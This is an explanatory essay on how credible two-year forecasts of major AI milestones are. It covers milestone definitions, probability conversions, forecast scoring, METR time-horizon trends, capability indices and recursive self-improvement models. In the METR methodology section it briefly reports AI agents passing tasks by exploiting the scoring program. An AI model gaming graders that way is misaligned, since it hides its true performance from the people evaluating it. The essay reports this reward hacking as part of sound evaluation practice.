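# Forecasting the next major AI breakthrough: how credible are two-year predictions?

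## What is being forecast, and how a two-year forecast can be judged

AI forecasting means estimating when artificial intelligence will reach particular levels of ability, and how likely it is to reach them by a given date. Forecasters call these estimates "timelines". Much of the debate concerns the point at which AI systems could do AI research without people. Progress might then become self-reinforcing, because better systems would do better research and so produce still better systems.

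By late 2026, published forecasts differed by decades. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" during 2027, barring a large deliberate slowdown. All are at the AI Futures Project, a research group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*. In the Forecasting Research Institute's April and May survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave 2050 as the date for artificial general intelligence.

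Only part of the twenty-three-year gap between the 2027 and 2050 forecasts is disagreement, because the two groups were dating different events. The 2050 forecast is also the middle of a wide spread of dates, so we can't infer from it what those experts would say about the next two years.

### The milestones

AGI (artificial general intelligence) means, roughly, AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive work, and different people fill in the details differently. For that reason the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) keeps the word for loose talk and works with a ladder of narrower milestones. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe the lowest rung in terms of a choice that a company would make. Academic surveys have their own term, high-level machine intelligence, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors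 on the Future of AI*, put to AI researchers in 2023. In rough order of difficulty, the milestones are these:

| Milestone | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. |
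| AGI, in the expert panel's version | A system on general sale outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | An AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. |

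HLMI comes last because "every task" includes wiring a house and performing surgery, which the other milestones leave out. The order of the middle rows is less strict, because the panel's AGI requires less skill than TED-AI but adds conditions on price and availability.

In recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better still. RSI has no row of its own because it is a process. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes its full form as a system designing and developing its own successor with no human help. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, added that it had not yet reached that stage. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that RSI has no fixed starting moment, though one can still speak of a point where it has clearly begun and humans are less and less involved. Forecasters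 focus on an SAR because it would be close to that point.

In the AI Futures Project's model, an SAR must have as much "research taste" (skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from them) as a staff in which everyone is as good as the company's top researcher, while using 1% of the company's computing power. A TED-AI must be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. An SAR, by contrast, needs no knowledge of law or accounting, and it could exist inside one company for months before outsiders heard of it. The expert panel's event would be public, because the Forecasting Research Institute asked when more than half of the panellists would agree that AGI exists. An SAR could therefore arrive in December 2027 and the panel could still take years longer to agree.

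Wording alone can shift a forecast by decades. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about HLMI and others about "full automation of labour", in which machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 for all tasks (HLMI) and in 2116 for all occupations, even though an occupation is a bundle of tasks and machines that can do every task can presumably do every job. The form of the question also mattered. Respondents who named the year at which HLMI became 50% likely put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away.

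Definitions do not explain the whole gap, though. Lifland and colleagues also gave chances of between 35% and 65% that a TED-AI would arrive before 2028, and such a system would meet most of the panel's definition of AGI, price and general sale aside. The panel's date of 2050 carries a condition: it is the median for the case in which AGI arrives before 2100 at all, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Within that case the experts gave 25% by 2039. Multiplying the two answers gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, against 35–65% more than a decade sooner. (The product is rough, since the median of one answer times the median of another need not be anybody's actual view.)

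Some of the remaining difference may come from timing. The experts answered in spring, before the autumn report on Anthropic's pace of progress that did most to change Lifland and colleagues' forecast. But people who share both a definition and the news still differ. Mowshowitz, writing a week after Lifland and colleagues and using their term, put the probability of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models drafted and human researchers directed and checked, likewise find that people across the field with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

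### What a single date leaves out

A careful forecaster who gives a date has a probability distribution in mind, which assigns some probability to each of many possible years and some to "never". Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, examines the distribution that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project then held for the arrival of an AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by that point. The median, the year by which arrival was as likely as not, was 2030. The 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the distribution, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. A journalist could honestly have reported any of these years as Kokotajlo's forecast.

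Readers have already confused the peak of a forecast with its median. Seven months after publishing *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Ord observes that many media outlets had reported the scenario as a sharp prediction.

A median also doesn't show how likely someone thinks an event is in the near future. Ord's median is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific progress. Ord still gives such AI about one chance in five of arriving within five years, and told the interviewer Wiblin in August 2026 that it might conceivably come within nine months. "My median is 2038" and "it could happen next year" are both accurate reports of this view, although they sound like opposing positions.

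### From a median to a two-year chance

Where a forecaster has published only a median, a reader can get a rough two-year figure by assuming a constant hazard rate. The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose the chance is p every year. The probability that nothing has happened after t years is then (1 − p)^t. The median m is the time at which this probability has fallen to one half, so (1 − p)^m = 0.5, and the chance of arrival within two years comes out as

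1 − 0.5^(2/m).

With a median 10 years away, the chance of the event happening within two years is 1 − 0.5^(2/10), or about 13%. By the same rough calculation, an expert in 2026 whose median is 2050 can still allow about a 6% chance that it happens by 2028.

For the expert panel, 6% is probably too high. It doesn't account for the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century, and it fits the panel's other answers badly. A constant hazard with a median in 2050 would give a 25% chance by about 2036, but the experts said 2039. Starting from the 20% overall chance by 2039 and assuming a constant hazard over those thirteen years gives a little over 3% for two years.

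The problem is the assumption that the chance is constant. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains a well-known forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson that starts from this assumption. Davidson treated each year since 1956, when the Dartmouth Conference launched the field, as one trial with the same unknown chance of producing AGI. Each failed trial slightly lowers the estimate of that chance. When he counted trials in calendar years, his central estimate was a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. The method suits someone who knows almost nothing about how the work is going, but according to Epoch AI, it makes no sense once someone knows what fraction of the work is done.

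A tunnelling crew that digs about a kilometre a year has almost no chance of breaking through within two years if ten kilometres remain, but an excellent chance if only one remains. If the time remaining is about ten years, give or take three (a normal distribution with a standard deviation of three years), the chance of finishing within two years is about 0.4%, whereas the constant-hazard formula gives 13%. If the time remaining is two years, give or take one, the chance of finishing within three is 84%, whereas the formula gives 65%. The formula overestimates the chance when the goal is far off and underestimates it when the goal is close. Much of the disagreement among AI forecasters is about how far off the goal is.

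Real forecasts also have longer tails than a constant hazard allows. If the median is four years away, a constant hazard puts 90% of the probability within about 13 years. Kokotajlo's March 2026 forecast had the same median but put 10% of the probability more than about 25 years away. A longer tail is sensible for anyone unsure how much work remains, because if a decade passes without a breakthrough, the most likely explanation is that much more work was needed than it seemed.

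### Effective compute, a measure of the distance left

Many forecasters estimate how far off a milestone is by measuring progress in effective compute. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer spends on training a model. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a developer reach the same performance with fewer operations. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from algorithmic progress. A company that uses four times as many operations as last year, with methods three times as efficient, has increased its effective compute twelvefold.

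The choice of unit affects the answer even in a model as simple as Davidson's. When Davidson counted each 1% increase in the largest training run as a trial, instead of each calendar year, the central estimate for AGI by 2036 rose from 4% to 15%. Developers were increasing compute quickly, so the same fifteen years contained many more trials.

Some invented round numbers show how to convert growth in effective compute into a date. Suppose effective compute grows twelvefold a year, as in the example above, and a milestone needs 1,000 times today's level. The wait is log 1,000 ÷ log 12, or about 2.8 years. If the milestone needs 10,000 times today's level, the wait is 3.7 years, so underestimating the requirement tenfold moves the date by only eleven months. Now suppose AI help doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, so that two years of threefold gains happen in one. Methods then improve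 ninefold a year, effective compute grows 36-fold, and the original wait drops from 2.8 years to 1.9. The wait falls by less than half because the supply of chips has not sped up. Algorithmic progress is the part of effective compute growth that AI researchers could accelerate most directly, and in most of the AI Futures Project's simulations, software accounts for the larger share of progress towards AGI.

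The requirement is the weak point, because nobody knows how much effective compute an AC or an SAR takes. The AI Futures Project based its first figure for an AC on time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues listed the "huge weaknesses" of that approach, including that no one can say which time horizon corresponds to an AC, or whether any finite one does.

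Measuring present progress is awkward too. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model can compress text after the initial stage of its training. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be at that stage. But loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a forecaster who watched only loss would miss any improvement made there.

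### Scoring a forecast

One prediction, right or wrong, does not show how good a forecaster is. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, which can only be measured over many forecasts. The usual summary measure is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

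Suppose an event happens in year ten, and two forecasters estimate its probability at the start of each year. Each forecast is scored by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens that year and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 90% every year scores 0.81 for each of the first nine years and 0.01 for the tenth, an average of 0.73. One who says 10% every year scores 0.01 nine times and 0.81 once, an average of 0.09. The first forecaster will seem to have predicted the event when it happens, despite having a much worse record over the ten years.

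The forecaster who said 10% every year was perfectly calibrated, since the event happened in one year out of ten, but gave no warning of it. A third forecaster who said 10% for nine years and 90% in the tenth, when the event happened, would have scored 0.01. Only that record shows an ability to tell the year of the event from the others. For a threshold like the SAR, that is the ability that matters, and a good average score built up over years without an event is weak evidence of it.

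The end of 2027 will therefore settle less than people may expect. If one forecaster gives an SAR in 2027 a probability of 60% and another gives it 10%, its arrival would favour the first forecaster by six to one, while its absence would favour the second by 90 to 40, or a little over two to one. The absence of an SAR in 2027 would be modest evidence against the AI Futures Project's judgement, but would not come close to refuting it.

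### What a two-year forecast needs

A forecast can be scored only if it names an event that outsiders could recognise. An SAR is defined by a choice between all-AI and all-human research staffs. No company is likely to face that choice in earnest, so even well-informed people could dispute whether an SAR had arrived. The expert panel's AGI question has a clear test, a vote, though the vote may lag the event. A precise definition can still specify the wrong abilities. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers-advice charity, criticises the definition behind a much-quoted AGI question on the forecasting site Metaculus. The definition includes general robotic abilities, though an AI could do scientific research without them, and leaves out the long stretches of independent work that such research requires.

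The forecast also needs to state a probability and any conditions. "Likely in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown" cannot be scored if such a slowdown happens. The condition matters here because Kaplan was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that AI companies commit to halt at common limits until they can better understand and monitor their systems.

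A forecast can also be judged by the scored record of the person or method behind it, but such records are limited across the field. Sarma and colleagues name the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main shortcomings, because too few predictions about advanced AI have come due for anyone to check calibration.

A track record supports a forecast only if there is some reason to expect it to carry over. 80,000 Hours warns that people who have proved good at forecasting elections and economic data over short periods may have no special skill at forecasting long-range, radically new events. Measured trends have a different kind of record. The AI Futures Project's rule of thumb is that a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. By that rule, a trend that has held for several years can be extrapolated for another two. However, the rule covers only the trend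 itself, not the inference from a point on the trend line to a working SAR.

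## Extrapolating measured progress

The best-known trend in AI capability comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues studied AI agents, which are models that use tools and work through many steps. Agents seemed to struggle more to string many steps together than to complete any single one, so the researchers measured how long a task could be before agents began to fail at it. The models of early 2025 almost always succeeded at tasks that took people under four minutes, and rarely succeeded at tasks that took people more than about four hours.

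### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The version it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, ranging from about a second of work to more than 20 hours. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result as a pass or a fail.

METR then pays skilled professionals to do the tasks, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. These people start each task without prior context. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a "two-hour task" should therefore be understood as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer, since someone who already knew the project would finish sooner.

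Next, METR runs the AI on every task, usually six to eight times. Reviewers look for runs in which the AI got its pass by exploiting the scoring program, and correct those scores. METR then fits a logistic curve, which gives the probability p that the AI succeeds at a task that takes a person time t:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The values of h and β are fitted separately for each AI. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. On the same curve, the 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

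For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, h was about 12 hours. METR's published figures imply a β of about 0.6, and so an 80% horizon of only about 1 hour 10 minutes. The same curve gives Opus 4.6 an 82% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 17% chance of completing a task that takes one working month (167 hours). Nobody could check the last figure, because METR had no task longer than 30 hours.

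A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, so the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

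### The doubling time

The original paper found that the longest horizon among available models had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the measurement with more tasks and new testing software. The estimated doubling time over the whole period stayed at 196 days, but the revision shortened it by about 20% for recent models, from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023 and from 109 days to 89 for models since 2024. Most of the change came from the new tasks, which lowered the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%.

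One careful forecaster has already erred in choosing between the older and newer slopes. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast what the longest 50% horizon would be at the end of the year. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours, but Cotra allowed for a recent speed-up and chose a median of 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) recounts that Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and that the forecast already felt much too conservative.

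In May 2026, METR published an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, contains METR's latest measurements, with much longer tasks added. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the time horizon of the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is about a working week and doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is at the edge of what Cotra thought likely in January.

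### Extrapolating to a working month

Going from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes log₂(167/16), or 3.4, doublings. Counting from April 2026, models would reach a working month in about June 2027 if each doubling takes 131 days, or in about March 2028 if each takes seven months. The 80% version of the calculation can start from Opus 4.6, whose curve METR could fit with more confidence.

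| Success rate | Starting point | Doublings to 167 hours | At 131 days each | At seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours, April 2026 | 3.4 | June 2027 | March 2028 |
| 80% | 1 hour 10 minutes, February 2026 | 7.2 | August 2028 | April 2030 |

Asking for 80% success instead of 50% therefore costs 14 months at the faster pace and about two years at the slower one. (The unrounded 196 days would bring the dates in the last column forward by two to four months.)

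The starting point is also uncertain. If Mythos Preview's true horizon was 8.5 hours, the faster pace reaches a working month in October 2027. If it was 55 hours, models should have reached a working month in November 2026, which is unlikely because the figure from that month was a working week, or 40 hours. Starting from those 40 hours and doubling every 3.6 months gives about the start of July 2027, close to the first date in the table.

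In spring 2025, extrapolating the seven-month trend put the same milestone at around 2030. The same slope now gives a date two years earlier, because the models released since then were well above the old trend line.

### Sparse data at the long end

The measurements are weakest for the longest tasks, where the extrapolation starts. In the January version, only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those and relied on estimates for the other 26. Across all task lengths, 29% of the tasks had an expert's estimate instead of a usable measured time, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

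In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry compared such estimates with measured times where both existed, and found that about 80% of the estimates fell within a factor of four of the true length. Barry also found that leaving out the tasks METR had made public cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over seven, almost entirely because of a handful of machine-learning research problems. With so little data, the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The problem was worse by June, when METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities, though the results looked roughly on trend.

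Errors in the measured time horizons affect the trend's slope less than its level. If every horizon were twice its true length, the doubling time would still be correct. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty about human task times through the calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at 131 days per doubling, that would move a forecast date by only about five months.

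An error that grows with task length would distort the slope, however, plausibly in either direction. The longest tasks in a noisy collection are likely to include many whose length was overestimated, so Barry suspects the horizons estimated for the strongest models are too long. The correction for Opus 4.6 might be 25–40%, though Barry stresses that this figure is very uncertain. On the other hand, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most able people, those tasks would look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data.

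### Dependence on the fitted curve

Barry altered the results so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its results were now strictly better, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. This happened because real models sometimes fail very easy tasks. A steep logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability, so including them flattens the fitted curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. A 35% cut would delay the June 2027 date by less than three months.

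Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine how a task's difficulty for an AI rises with the time it takes a human, and found that difficulty barely rises between two minutes and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4, from 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes, so some of the doublings behind the 131-day figure may have required little improvement in ability.

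Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Growth has not slowed since models left the easy stretch. The best measured horizon rose from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, to at least 16 hours the following April. That is more than one and a half doublings in under five months.

### Low bars and tidy tasks

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has objected that 50% success is a low bar, and for many jobs it plainly is. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty ones could ruin the result. Taken literally, the Opus 4.6 curve gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds, which mainly shows that the fit is unreliable so far from the middle. METR also points out that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. If that continues, a higher bar makes the predicted date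 later without changing the growth rate.

A more serious objection is that METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers a program can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR's *Notes*, an index of its shorter research, summarises a comparison from March 2026 that used agents' fixes for problems in a standard coding benchmark. The people who maintain the software would have rejected about half of the fixes that had passed the automatic tests.

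METR included some messy tasks in its November update. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its own researchers judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, gives a likely reason. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check an answer immediately. It is harder to use for tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to show.

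Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap using data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. Naam compared these data with a 26.7-hour horizon at 80% success for September 2026. The OpenAI figure was 133 times shorter, or about 12 minutes, and the Google figure was 177 times shorter, or about nine minutes.

The 26.7-hour figure, however, comes from converting scores on another index into time horizons, not from a METR measurement, and it looks high. Extending Opus 4.6's 80% horizon to September at 131 days per doubling gives about three and a half hours, which would still leave a large gap with OpenAI's figure, about 18-fold. If the gap stayed constant, real work would lag behind the benchmark by about four doublings, or a year and a half at the faster pace. A constant gap would be consistent with METR's finding that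 horizons in other fields grow at similar rates from different levels. But Naam reports that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October, and if it keeps widening, adjusting the forecast by a fixed lag will not correct it.

### Whether the trend will bend

Exponential growth in a physical process eventually stops, and AI training depends on chips, electricity and money. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay written soon after the January revision, sets out a specific case for a slowdown. Horizons had grown about threefold a year before 2024 and were now growing about tenfold. The essay links the faster pace to reinforcement learning, which started out as a small share of computing budgets, so developers could expand it very quickly. Once it takes a sizeable share, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. The essay expected this to happen in 2026 or 2027, with growth then returning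 to a slower pace. (It still gave a median of three years to AGI.)

A bend of this kind delays far milestones more than near ones. Suppose growth drops from tenfold to threefold a year at the start of 2027. The 50% horizon then reaches a working month in August 2027, a delay of about four months. The 80% horizon, which has much further to go, reaches it in the summer of 2029, a delay of about 16 months.

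How much progress slows also depends on how much of it comes from compute. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities, and that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If so, slower growth in training compute would slow progress less than the essay implies. It would still have some effect, because researchers also need compute for the experiments that produce better algorithms, and Kaplan called it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

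So far the horizon data show no sign of departing from exponential growth. When METR compared curves in 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. The data can't rule out a ceiling, but METR does not fit an S-shaped curve because the early part of one looks just like an exponential, and small changes in the data would put the estimated ceiling almost anywhere.

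### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A time horizon depends on one collection of tasks, whereas the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI assumes that each model has a single capability C and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. A model's expected score on a benchmark is then σ(α(C − D)), where σ is the same S-shaped function that METR uses. Epoch AI finds the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores.

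This lets Epoch AI compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose, with every slope set to 1, that an old model scores 50% on benchmark A and a newer one scores 90%. The newer model is then 2.2 units more capable, because σ(2.2) is about 0.9. If it scores only 10% on a harder benchmark B, then B's difficulty is 2.2 units above the newer model's capability. A third model that scores 50% on B must be 4.4 units above the first, even if nobody ever ran it on A. The drawback is that the units are harder to interpret, as Nguyen and Fithian note, and nobody can say what an extra ten points would let a model do.

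Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested whether progress had sped up. It fitted several curves to past data and compared how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three of its four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Epoch AI attributed the speed-up to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and which OpenAI introduced in 2024. The measures focus heavily on coding and mathematics, so the speed-up may not extend much beyond those fields.

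Trends at individual companies suggest another reason for caution. In late 2026 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that the slope of the best ECI scores had roughly doubled in the second half of 2024, but that OpenAI's models accounted for the change. Anthropic's slope doubled only in late 2025. Each company had sped up once, by a similar amount, rather than the whole industry speeding up twice.

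Many people attribute the later break, which also appears in Anthropic's internal index, to AI tools that help with AI research. nostalgebraist asks why it should not simply be the effect of reasoning models, reaching Anthropic a year late. The two explanations imply different forecasts for the next two years. A new training method that each company adopts once makes the line steeper but leaves it straight, whereas AI assistance, if it caused the break, should steepen the line again as it improves.

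Pretraining loss has fallen much faster since February 2026, but the ECI and METR's own index show no such break. OpenAI published loss figures for 13 of its models, tested on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the logarithmic measure fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation for this gap, which is that models differ in how well they use additional output when they work on a problem. A forecaster would therefore expect a dramatic change in 2027 if they extrapolated the loss figures, but not if they extrapolated the ECI.

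Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that such disagreements are inherent in the subject because no scale of AI capability has equal steps. One degree Celsius is the same temperature difference anywhere on a thermometer, but nobody knows whether a move from 140 to 150 on the ECI is as large an improvement as one from 150 to 160. Words like "exponential" and "acceleration" therefore describe the scale as much as the AI. Forecasters can partly avoid this problem by predicting only when a trend line will cross a given level, which doesn't require equal steps. But the prediction still assumes that the line stays straight on the chosen scale.

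### How fast a test can fall

Single benchmarks are even worse guides, because their scores can't go below zero or above 100%. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like environments without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quoted.

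Low scores on a new test are poor evidence that scores will stay low for the next two years. On an S-shaped curve, every model well below a benchmark's difficulty scores close to zero, whether it is one year or ten years from solving it. A score of under 1%, which had looked like evidence that models were far from solving the test, did not show how far away they were.

Models with high scores can still fall short at real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, from the same month, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees.

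### Have discoveries sped up?

If AI is already speeding up research, there should be more discoveries. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush tested this in METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) by collecting public records of discoveries and looking for a change in slope around January 2026. AI agents gathered and analysed the data, and Cunningham and Rush warn that mistakes probably remain.

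The change was sharpest in software security. The maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed six vulnerabilities in 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. AI found at least 18 of the 39. Microsoft was disclosing vulnerabilities at about 2.5 times its 2025 rate. The number of more severe flaws grew more slowly, and the number that attackers had exploited grew more slowly still. The security firm VulnCheck counted 45% more known vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more exploited ones.

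In mathematics, Cunningham and Rush found that progress had probably accelerated, but that the acceleration was hard to measure. Monthly papers in combinatorics roughly doubled between January and July, to 743, but the number of papers is a poor measure of their value. AI had also helped to solve three problems from well-known lists, which they considered weak evidence. Their assessment was soon out of date. In August, six of the seven Millennium Prize Problems were still open. OpenAI published an AI-found solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September, and mathematicians using AI proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November.

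The third category, optimisation, is the closest to AI research. Cunningham and Rush followed seven long-running efforts to make algorithms better or faster, including work on chess engines and data compression, and a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. None clearly accelerated. AI had contributed five improvements to the training contest, but they made up a fairly small share of the total progress.

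Cunningham and Rush find this somewhat puzzling, since several groups had reported that AI could improve algorithms cheaply. One possible explanation is that people spent far more on using AI to find vulnerabilities than on using it to improve algorithms. Another is that companies that find better ways to train models have good reason to keep them secret. The public record to August is therefore evidence against a general acceleration of algorithmic work, but much weaker evidence about work inside the leading AI companies.

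### Which level would count as automated research?

The working month in the extrapolation above is a convenient round number, and no experiment has linked it to an Automated Coder or a superhuman AI researcher.

METR uses more than its chart to judge whether a model can automate research. In June 2026 it judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research and development on leading projects that last several weeks. It based this partly on information from Anthropic and partly on an open-ended research task in which the model had focused on the wrong measures of success. Mythos 5.2, which METR examined in September, did substantially better than an earlier Anthropic model on tasks with checkable answers, but METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

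Nobody knows how far research can be divided into shorter tasks. METR does not count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because different people could solve them at the same time. If a research project divides into week-long pieces that someone can check along the way, models with the horizons of November 2026 might already do most of it. If it depends on remembering a year of failed experiments and knowing what they had in common, a one-month horizon is too short. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which the 50% trend reaches in October 2028 at the faster pace and in about May 2030 at the slower one. An AI that reached that level on checkable software tasks could still design evaluations that METR's researchers would not use.

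## Theory: would automated AI research speed itself up?

Forecasts of very powerful AI within two years usually assume faster progress than measured trends suggest. Lifland and colleagues, for example, expected an SAR during 2027 and thought a TED-AI could well follow before 2028. AI would then have a few months to go from being the best AI researcher to being the best expert in nearly every field, which is plausible only if automating AI research speeds it up a lot.

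The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, said that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically, for example if AI speeds up AI research.

### From Good's argument to a growth equation

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design even better machines, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) later published a reply questioning whether the explosion follows, since machine design may have diminishing returns, as chess does. If a machine improves at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence, its intelligence after time T grows like T log T. The machine would keep improving itself, but only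 slightly faster than linearly, so there would be no explosion.

Economists have a model that covers both possibilities. Charles Jones published it in 1995 to describe innovation in general, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by how little training compute it needs to reach a given level of performance. If a new method needs half as much compute, A has doubled. (The compute needed to match GPT-2, a model from 2019, on pretraining loss fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.) In suitable units, the equation is

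growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β).

R is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. At λ = 1, twice the effort gives twice the growth, and a lower λ means researchers increasingly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, doubling A halves the growth that a given amount of effort produces. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, β has been large enough that steady progress required ever more research effort.

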